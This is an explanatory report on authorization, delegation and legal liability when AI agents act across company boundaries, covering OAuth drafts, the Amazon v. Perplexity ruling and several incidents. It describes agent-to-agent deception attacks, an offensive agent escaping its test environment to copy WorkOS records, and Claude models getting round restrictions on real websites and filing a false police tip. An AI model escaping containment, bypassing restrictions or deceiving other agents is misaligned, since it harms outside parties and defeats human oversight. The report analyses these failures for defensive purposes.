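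### Microsoft's taxonomy and the search for a real attack

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published on June 4, 2026, adds seven categories to a list from April 2025. One of them, "inter-agent trust escalation", covers this kind of failure. A compromised agent gives a false identity or claims permissions it does not have, and the agent assigning tasks does not check. Microsoft recommends that, in high-risk settings, every message between agents carry a verifiable identity, and that no agent receive extra permissions because of what it says about its own role.

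These measures would have prevented only some of the failures. Unit 42's research assistant did not need a false identity or inflated permissions, because it was the agent the financial assistant had meant to contact and it asked for things the financial assistant was able to do. Even a perfect identity check would have let the conversation go ahead.

The update draws on a year of test attacks against deployed systems, so it is closer to practice than most of the experiments. However, Microsoft doesn't report how often trust escalation occurred. Its testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, for example by wearing reviewers down with requests. This is a problem for AppOmni and Unit 42, which both rely heavily on approval. Microsoft still recommends it, but wants the approval screen to describe the action the software is about to take without relying on the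 agent's own account.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of attackers using one company's agent to deceive another company's agent. The nearest candidate is an incident involving a Google code repository. In *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent Against Agent"), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) presents it as the first attack in which one agent recruited another. According to the headline, an AI bot deceived another bot and almost broke into the repository. Researchers often stage such attacks to find weaknesses, so the incident would count as a real attack only if it were confirmed that criminals or spies were behind it.

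### From the laboratory to different companies

None of the main tests involved agents that different organizations actually ran.

| Test | Who ran the agents | Bearing on agents from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Peer agents and malicious software, 2025 | One research team, as a single system | Suggestive only |
| Requests from self-declared agents, 2026 | Nobody: each model answered a written message | Suggestive only, for a first contact between strangers |
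| Teams of programmers, 2026 | One research team, with a shared goal | Suggestive only |
| ServiceNow's agents, 2025 | One organization, in a commercial product | Suggestive only |
| Agent session smuggling, 2025 | Unit 42, which ran both sides | A simulation, using a protocol meant for several organizations |

Critics can also object that the laboratory agents had too much access and too few checks. Lupinacci and colleagues let theirs run almost any program and deliberately kept the security instructions brief. Unit 42's financial assistant could buy shares without anyone's approval. A careful company would allow neither. The test with the network tool supports the objection, because restricting the tool completely stopped the attack through another agent. The success rates from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents fail.

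But deployed systems are not always set up carefully. AppOmni's attack worked on a commercial product with default settings, and Microsoft's testers succeeded against systems in use. Surapani and colleagues find few documented deployments that can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterward.

Tighter access also leaves a harder problem, which is that an agent's permissions can allow an action its principal does not want. The financial assistant was able to buy shares, so a check of its permissions alone would have approved the purchase. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish between information that influences a decision and authority to act on it. A research assistant's report may give a good reason to buy shares, but the decision to let an agent buy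 them belongs to the user. They add that permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to someone else.

Some automatic checks can help. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that judge whether an action contributes to the user's task, or that trace where the sensitive details in a request came from. Either might have stopped the share purchase. However, the first kind of check works only if the system has information about the task. In the calendar example, vendor B's agent has the employee's instructions, but cloud service C receives only a valid token and a request for calendar entries. If company D's agent misleads B's agent, C has little basis for refusing, and company A depends on B to notice that B's agent has made a mistake.

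## What a token can prove about a chain of agents

When a request for the employee's calendar reaches cloud service C, the accompanying token may be C's only information about the agents behind the request. Several groups of engineers want tokens to show which agents handled a request and what authority each one had. Most of this work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and at the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. The basic standard dates from 2020, but most of the proposals for agents are still drafts.

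### How one token becomes another

The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. To bring in company D's agent, vendor B sends C's authorization server a token for the employee, and can add a second token that identifies whoever will act for her. B also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The server checks the tokens, applies its own rules, and either issues a new token or refuses. Jones and colleagues let each server decide whether the requesting program must prove its identity, but warn that without this proof, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

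Engineers call each piece of information in a token a claim. The subject claim ("sub") names the person whose authority the request relies on, and the actor claim ("act") names the program now acting for her. At each exchange, the server can place the old actor claim inside a new one, which builds up a history. Suppose D's agent passes the hotel search to an agent at company E. Authority has now made three hops: from the employee to B, from B to D, and from D to E. The main claims in the token that E's agent presents to C might look like this:

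```
{
  "iss": "C's authorization server",
  "aud": "C's calendar server",
  "sub": "employee at company A",
  "scope": "see-free-times",
  "act": {
    "sub": "company E's agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "company D's agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "vendor B's agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the one that should accept it. The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. The authorization server signs the whole token, so E's agent can't remove D from the history without invalidating the signature.

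C must not use this history to decide whether to grant access. Under the standard, it may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and the earlier actors are "informational only". If company A has banned D, C's calendar server must not reject the token just because D appears in it as an earlier actor. The authorization server has to enforce the ban sooner, when it decides whether to issue a token to D or E. Jones and colleagues don't explain the rule, but a likely reason is that the authorization server deals directly with the current actor and may have copied the earlier names from a previous token.

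In February 2026 a participant on the IETF's OAuth mailing list argued that the history could also be false. The standard requires the server to check that each token it receives is valid, but not that the tokens belong together. By this argument, a compromised intermediary could combine genuine tokens from different delegations and obtain a signed record of a chain that never existed. The false history would not gain anyone access to a service that follows the rule on earlier actors. But an auditor might rely on it, as might software that checks whether a person was involved or how many hops a request has made. The participant did not report any attack that used this potential weakness.

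The standard has an optional claim that names who may act next for the subject, and one suggested fix is to make it compulsory. Other suggestions are to require each entry in the history to match the next, and to have every server sign a receipt for the exchange it performed. Another participant replied that agents often discover partners while they work, so nobody could list them all in advance. Instead, an agent could ask the authorization server for approval whenever it needs a new partner, and the server could check with the user if the risk is high.

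### Proposals for crossing company boundaries

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the OAuth working group alone. A draft carries more weight once the working group adopts it, and more again once the IETF's steering group approves it for publication.

Identity chaining is the furthest along. The draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) has been approved by the steering group and was waiting for its final edit in August. It connects the authorization servers of two companies. B's agent gives B's server a token for the employee and gets back a short-lived grant addressed to C's server. C's server checks that B's server signed the grant, works out which of C's users it refers to, and issues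 an access token under C's own rules. The same steps repeat at the next company boundary.

For this to work, C must already have B's public key and accept B's authority to issue such grants. The draft does not specify how companies should decide whom to trust. After a reviewer rated it "Not Ready" in May 2026, Kasselman (2026) replied that OAuth standards leave deployment-specific settings to implementers unless they affect interoperability. That is reasonable, but it means the standard relies on C's trust in B without giving C any reason for that trust. If attackers took over B's authorization server, they could sign grants for any employee whom C allows B to vouch for, much as the SolarWinds intruders forged sign-ins with their victims' keys.

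In cross-app access, a special case of identity chaining, B's agent requests access to C through A's identity provider. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on the fact that C already trusts this provider for sign-ins. (JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) B's agent presents a signed statement that the employee has signed in, and the provider applies A's policy before issuing a grant for C. The employee sees no consent screen at C. With an ordinary consent grant, the connection between the two applications isn't visible to the identity provider. Cross-app access could therefore help with the problem at Vercel, where an employee connected an agent that nobody at the company had assessed. It would solve the problem only if the cloud service also stopped accepting consent from individual employees.

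D could not reuse B's grant at another service, because each hop needs a new one. To get one in the same way, D would need its own relationship with the identity provider, so company A would then get to decide about D. The drawback is that B's agent could not start working through D as soon as it found D in a registry. The draft also lets a request name an actor but leaves the rules for checking actors to future extensions. It warns about mismatched inputs like those in the February discussion. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft, and its May 2026 version was due to expire on November 22 unless renewed.

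*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers requests inside one organization. When a request arrives, a central service issues a signed token that fixes who made it, its purpose and its details. Every internal program that works on the request receives this token, which should last minutes at most. At a vendor with hundreds of customers, this would make it harder for one compromised program to invent requests in other customers' names. The token can contain internal details that partners shouldn't see, so DeCock describes a separate draft for exchanging the token for a grant that contains only what the partner needs. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) applies the design to agents without adding a new kind of token. The working group has reached consensus on the main draft and planned to send it to the steering group in December 2026.

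Other drafts add to the history itself. The actor claim records only who each agent is, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose that each hop also preserve what the user authorized and limit what the next agent may do. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose and whether they treat it as declared or verified. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) proposes separately signed evidence for each earlier hop, because a service that sees only a list of actors has to take the earlier ones on trust. These are all individual proposals. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and these versions were due to expire between October 29 and December 17, 2026.

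The table compares what each approach would give C. The last two rows describe the drafts' goals, since nobody has settled their details.

| Approach | What C can check | Whom C must still trust | What a compromised intermediary could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Which user and current actor the server named | The authorization server | Misuse its own permissions, or perhaps obtain a false history |
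| Identity chaining | That the previous company's server signed the grant | That server and whoever guards its key | Request anything its own server allows |
| Cross-app access | That A's identity provider approved this application for this user | The identity provider | Use approved access for another purpose |
| Transaction tokens | Inside C only: that a request's details have not changed since it arrived | C's own token service | Send a harmful request in the first place |
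| Attenuated tokens | That each agent's permissions fit within the previous agent's | Whoever enforces the limits | Do harm within its remaining permissions |
| Verifiable actor chains | That the listed agents really took part | Each agent to guard its own key | Take part openly and ask for the wrong thing |

### Attenuation, with and without enforcement

Let P₀ be the employee's permissions, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be those of B's, D's and E's agents. Attenuation requires that P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, meaning that each set lies within the previous one in the chain. If agent n requests the set of permissions Rₙ, the authorization server can enforce this rule by granting only those that are also in the previous set, so that Pₙ = Rₙ ∩ Pₙ₋₁. A carelessly designed server might instead check every request against the employee's permissions, granting Pₙ = Rₙ ∩ P₀.

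Suppose the employee can see free times, read meeting details, add meetings and delete meetings. The same requests then have different results:

| Agent | Requests | Receives with enforcement | Receives without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | See free times, read details, add meetings | See free times, read details, add meetings | See free times, read details, add meetings |
| D's | See free times, add meetings, delete meetings | See free times, add meetings | See free times, add meetings, delete meetings |
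| E's | See free times, read details | See free times | See free times, read details |

Without enforcement, D's agent can delete meetings even though B's agent never could, and E's agent can read details that D's agent cannot. C's calendar server would have no basis for rejecting these requests, because the employee herself has all of these permissions.

A poorly framed request can also widen an agent's authority by accident. Under the token exchange standard, an agent that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every combination of them. An agent that needs to read a calendar and write expense claims might list "read", "write" and both services in one request, which would ask for four permissions instead of two, including permission to change the calendar.

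Enforcement is harder between companies. Schwenkschuster and colleagues expect an authorization server to verify that the requested scopes are no more powerful than those in the token it received. But every service defines its own scopes, and their draft gives no common format for translating them. They ask only that both sides agree on what the scopes mean. Authority can also last longer even as its scope narrows, because a transaction token may expire after the token it came from if the issuing service allows this.

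Attenuation also does not control what happens to data an agent has already read. B's agent can read the meeting details and send them to D's agent as ordinary text, whatever D's token allows. In the calendar example, this may be the greater danger, since D could learn client names without contacting C.

### Stolen tokens and late cancellations

Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that bearer tokens "remain the predominantly deployed access token type". The alternative is to bind a token to its holder. In the version Parecki and colleagues describe, B's agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key into the grant. When the agent presents the grant, it must also present a proof signed with the private key. C's authorization server checks that the fingerprints match, so a thief who had only the grant could not use it.

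This protection is optional in the draft. An identity provider could ignore the agent's key and return an ordinary grant, so Parecki and colleagues advise the agent to check for the fingerprint. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that is always bound to its holder and carries evidence of the chain to the next exchange.

Binding tokens to keys would have helped more in some of the 2025 and 2026 thefts than in others. The old tokens from Gainsight would have been useless to anyone without the matching keys. But at Klue, the intruder added code to the system that used the tokens, and might have been able to use the keys there too. Binding also doesn't help when another agent deceives the rightful holder.

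Short lifetimes limit the damage after a theft and how long an agent keeps its access after the employee withdraws her approval. In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' examples, the grant and the access token each last 60 seconds. If the employee withdrew her approval just after B's agent received a grant, the agent could wait almost a minute before using it and then have another minute of access, so it could keep access for about two minutes after the withdrawal. In examples from the cross-app access draft, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds and an access token 86,400 seconds, so the agent could keep access for more than 24 hours. These figures are illustrations, not recommended settings, but a short-lived grant does not guarantee short-lived access.

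For the same reason, Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise C against issuing refresh tokens in exchange for such grants. A refresh token could let B's agent keep its access at C after the employee had signed out or lost her own access. If C doesn't issue one, the agent has to return to its own authorization server for each new grant, and that server can refuse.

Companies can also warn one another about security events using three standards that the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved in September 2025. One of them, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), lets a service notify others immediately that a session has ended, a credential has changed or a device no longer meets security rules. Implementers first tested their products against the final versions that October, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

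CAEP leaves many technical choices open, which makes it harder to connect two companies' systems. The OpenID Foundation drafted another document to narrow these choices, but reported that its working group decided on September 15, 2026, to revise it and restart the reviews. The new reviews take 75 days, and a two-week vote normally follows, so the document could not become final before mid-December.

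A system like this might have helped after the Drift breach, because a single warning could have reached every service set up to receive it, but only once someone had noticed the theft.

C may also have trouble acting on a warning, because exchanged tokens are not closely tied to the originals. C would need its own record of which tokens D and E had obtained with B's stolen one.

### What the agent protocols leave open

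Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to one another through Agent2Agent, but neither protocol provides the missing proof. MCP began without any authentication. South reports that its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth that requires protection against interception of the codes that programs exchange for tokens. MCP also recommends that services leave sign-in and permission decisions to a dedicated authorization server. But *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that OAuth 2.1 treats delegation and scope just as the older version did.

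MCP's larger gap comes after the agent has signed in to an MCP server. The server often has to sign in to another service, such as Salesforce or GitHub, to do what the agent asks. In October 2025, South found that MCP had not fully standardized this second sign-in and that developers often built their own. If C's calendar sits behind such a server, the server adds another hop, and whether any record shows that hop depends on whoever built the server.

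*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes Agent2Agent as helping agents find each other and using signatures to reveal tampering, while leaving all identity and authorization decisions to other protocols. It also finds gaps in how the protocol handles token lifetimes, scopes and consent. B's agent could therefore verify a signature from D's agent and still have no proof that anyone at company A had authorized D.

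### Proofs, trials and mismatched logs

Ibrahim and Li offer the most formal treatment of attenuation. They argue that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent's situation keeps changing. In their system, an authorization service keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom and consults it for every action. An agent gets access only if both the organization's existing rules and a valid delegation allow it. A delegation can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only on secure hardware.

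Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions preserve the existing rules and that agents cannot gain access without proper authority. They also measure how much the additional checks slow the system down on large synthetic sets of permissions. The proofs are valuable, but they apply only to a system whose map is complete and correct. That is a realistic goal within one company, but in the calendar example, A, B, C and D would have to share a map or keep several maps consistent, and each might prefer not to reveal its partners.

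There is little public evidence that companies use identity chaining or transaction tokens with each other. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) describes a live public demonstration of both, which its operator offered for testing with other implementations. Customers of DeCock's employer, Duende, can build identity chaining themselves using its sign-in software, but as of August 2026 Duende had not committed to supporting it more formally. Limited use is normal for a new standard, but it means we don't yet know how well the designs would work under attack.

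According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret codes that identify a program to a service. If ten agents use one key, no later token can reliably show which of them started a chain.

After an incident, investigators would want to follow a request through every company's records. No standard yet makes different companies' audit logs match, and Otsuka and colleagues find none that covers a delegation from beginning to end. Identity chaining lets each server rename the user, remove details and choose its own format for the rest. This protects privacy, because D doesn't need to know everything A knows about its employee. But B and C might then record the same person under different names, with no shared reference number to connect the entries. Transaction tokens don't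 solve this, because they stay inside one company.

### A complete record of an unwanted action

Even a complete and accurate record would show only who delegated to whom, not whether the employee wanted what the last agent did. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. When Unit 42's financial assistant bought shares that its user had not asked for, a perfect record would have listed the right user and agents without showing that the user had not requested the purchase.

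One response is to put the task's purpose in the token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues want transaction tokens to state a purpose as narrowly as possible, and Liu and colleagues want each hop to preserve what the user authorized. C could then refuse a request for a year of appointments if the stated purpose were to book one trip. However, someone has to turn the employee's instruction into a statement that C's software can check. If B's agent does this and has misunderstood her, or another agent has misled it, the token will carry the wrong purpose through the whole chain.

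A new IETF draft would instead have a person approve the particular action. In DeCock's example, an agent is about to transfer $5,000. The bank would at first refuse and return a signed description of the transfer. The agent would have to pass this unchanged to an authorization server, which would find the right person to approve it. After approval, the agent would receive a token for that transfer alone. Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases.

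This addresses part of Microsoft's concern about approval screens that rely on the agent's own description of an action, because the description comes from the service that will carry it out. Reviewers may still not read the description, and repeated requests could presumably still wear them down. The method therefore suits rare and serious actions, such as transferring money or exporting a whole calendar, much better than the hundreds of small requests an agent may make in an hour. It is still an early draft.

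Ibrahim and Li rely more on limits that apply whatever the agent decides to do. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company's network. This limit can't show that she wanted a particular message read, but it makes some unwanted actions impossible.

Otsuka and colleagues doubt that measures like these will be enough. They argue that verifying intent is a structural problem that more engineering alone will not solve. They are probably right about open-ended instructions, such as asking an agent to sort out an email thread, because the employee may not have decided what she wants in every case. But if the action is a transfer of a stated sum to a stated account, she can approve that exact transfer before it happens, and the token can prove that someone with her credentials approved it.

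## Whose act it is when an agent enters another company's system

Some agents never present a token of their own. They use a website as a person would, signed in to the user's account, so the company that runs the site may see only its customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over such an agent, and on August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one entering Amazon's computers. That ruling is harder to apply when no customer asked the agent to enter. In October 2026, a security researcher's agent copied customer records from WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, although nobody had sent it there.

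### How Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. It works much like other browsers but includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products on Amazon when the user asks. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out.

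Perplexity's servers help decide where to click, but the requests reach Amazon from the user's computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained this arrangement to the court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found the brief consistent with how both companies described their systems.

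Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Programs usually identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) sent on October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer complained that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued a few days later.

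Amazon also had objections unrelated to security. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon complained the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also pointed to the billions of dollars it had invested in its shopping experience. Even a safe agent could cost Amazon money by skipping its recommendations, so Amazon has a commercial reason to want such agents to identify themselves.

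### The user's permission and Amazon's

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a California law.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision seemed to help Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had voluntarily given their Facebook passwords to a company that combined their social media accounts in one place, and the company continued after Facebook told it to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform may withdraw an outside company's access even if the platform's users consent to it, and that continuing after a written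 demand to stop violates the CFAA.

On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney applied much the same reasoning to Perplexity. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. If the same rule governed the calendar example, cloud service C could shut out vendor B's agent even if the employee still wanted the agent's help.

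Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained that way. Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold just before it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The ban therefore seems never to have taken effect, although some later accounts say it kept Comet out of Amazon.

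In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort". That is harsh, because *Power Ventures* led fairly directly to her result if Perplexity was the one entering Amazon's computers. That premise was the weak point, since each visit involved a user, an agent and a company.

The appeals judges focused on this question at the hearing in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news agency report carried by Stockopedia.

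### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for the three-judge panel.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The panel read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing Amazon.

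Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, the panel then defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it. In the panel's view, the user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them. *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

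The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

The California claim failed for the same reason, though California law defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes unauthorized access. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

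Calling the Assistant a tool rules out the software as the one who acted, but the act could still be the user's or Perplexity's. The choice between them turned on the route that the requests took. The California claim best shows why that choice is difficult. A customer who asks for a cheap toaster causes a visit to Amazon, but Perplexity's servers then help choose the pages and buttons. One could reasonably conclude that both the customer and Perplexity caused the visit.

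If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user might also be liable if a court later found the access unauthorized. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The panel's remarks on lenity suggest that it would not welcome criminal charges against users, but it did not rule on this. It also noted that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service.

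### What the panel left open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It limited its decision to the two computer access laws and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these claims. Perplexity could still be liable for breach of contract or for torts such as negligence.

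The panel also did not have to decide whether a customer's permission can replace Amazon's, because it found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* therefore remains in force. An AI company that itself enters a website after the owner has told it to stop cannot count on its users' consent as a defense.

Cooley's lawyers conclude that the result might change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. The table below applies the panel's reasoning to several arrangements. The court considered only the first, so the others are predictions.

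| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the other system | Who probably accesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, at a user's request | The user's | The user |
| An agent that runs entirely on the user's computer | The user's | The user, more clearly than with Comet |
| An agent that operates a browser on its vendor's servers | The vendor's | The vendor |
| Vendor B's agent, which reads a calendar at cloud service C with a token | The vendor's | The vendor, with C's permission until C revokes the token |
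| An agent on the user's computer that chooses sites the user never mentioned | The user's | Unclear |

A customer might not notice any difference between the first and third arrangements, and their effect on Amazon could be identical. But the vendor is probably not violating the CFAA in one arrangement, and may be violating it in the other if Amazon has told it to stay away. A company that wants to avoid liability can therefore move part of its software onto customers' computers without changing what the agent does.

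The distinction has some merit. Someone who controls the computer that connects to a website can usually see what it is doing and switch it off, and a rule based on network traffic is easier to apply than one based on how much each party contributed to a decision. But an agent's user may see very little of what the agent does, even on her own computer.

Goldman thinks that under the opinion, courts may examine exactly what an AI company does to help its users, and that the company becomes responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line." He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs. He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves with continuing help from RMG. Under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the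 brokers instead.

The decision protects fewer agents than its result suggests. Vendors that keep customers' tokens on their own systems, as Salesloft and Context.ai did, probably access the other company's computers themselves. They normally have permission, because the other company issued the tokens. If company D's agent used vendor B's token without telling C, D would have a much weaker claim to permission, and an employee's general approval of B might not help D.

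### Amazon turns to its terms of service

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed one of the court's earlier decisions, according to MLex (2026). Amazon also wrote in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on September 10, leaving the case to continue in the district court.

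On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint there. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is only an accusation, but it could change the answer about who accessed Amazon, because the August ruling depends on what those servers did.

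Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the day before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the assistant can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

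*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains why Amazon did not use robots.txt, the file websites traditionally use to request that automated programs stay out of certain pages. The file identifies programs by name, and Muse had no name for Amazon to list. Even if Muse had a name, listing it would only have been a request to stay out.

Amazon evidently found another way to recognize Muse, so a website does not always need an agent's cooperation to block it. A smaller company might find this much harder. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider struggle over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions, but most of them probably did not expect those conditions to determine which software could help them shop.

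### The agent that nobody sent to WorkOS

At Amazon, everyone knew which company had made the agent and roughly what its users wanted. WorkOS knew neither when it found that someone had copied records from an internal tool its sales and customer teams used.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to October 25. On October 30 the agent retrieved records in bulk. That day, after the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS closed off the tool. The company began notifying customers on November 2.

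The records included names, phone numbers, account histories, and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. A few of the support messages contained the email addresses of people who used products made by WorkOS's customers. Those people may never have heard of WorkOS. They are in the same position as Cloudflare's customers after the Drift breach.

WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that someone had used an AI-assisted framework for attacking computer systems. It linked to reports from Google and two security companies about the growing use of agents in real intrusions. A customer who read it would naturally have suspected criminals or spies. WorkOS could tell from its evidence what kind of software was used but not who was running it, and researchers use the same software as attackers.

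Then a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been testing how well an agent could carry out cyberattacks, and the agent had left its isolated test environment. Between November 3 and 5, the researcher supplied request details and times, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to WorkOS's records. WorkOS published the explanation on November 6, twelve days after the first access.

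The matching records are good evidence that the right person came forward, but there is less evidence about what happened to the data afterward. WorkOS reports that the researcher confirmed deleting all of it and sharing none. The researcher's cooperation makes this more believable, but a forensics firm cannot establish from request records that no other copy exists, so customers still have to take it on trust.

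WorkOS also accepted part of the blame, writing that its monitoring had not caught the activity soon enough and that the tool had lacked several protections it should have had. This is consistent with the researcher's acceptance of responsibility because, as with Context.ai and Vercel, each party had a separate opportunity to prevent the loss.

It is hard to say whose act this was under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. If the agent is a tool, it cannot be the person who accessed WorkOS. The researcher was operating the tool but, by WorkOS's account, did not intend it to contact WorkOS, and the CFAA requires intentional access. It is therefore possible that no one violated that law, even though an agent copied a company's records without permission. A prosecutor might reply that the researcher deliberately ran software designed to break into computers. The answer could depend on how much the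 researcher knew about the risk that the agent would leave the test environment.

Intent matters less in a claim for negligence, where WorkOS or its customers could ask whether the researcher had taken reasonable care.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have had similar problems. An OpenAI incident in July 2026 involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other services. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

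In one July incident, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

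Anthropic could identify the model responsible because the activity had taken place in its own evaluations and internal work, whereas the police had only the tip. When an agent does something it shouldn't during a test, the organization running the test may be the only one able to explain what happened, and may also have the most to lose by explaining it.

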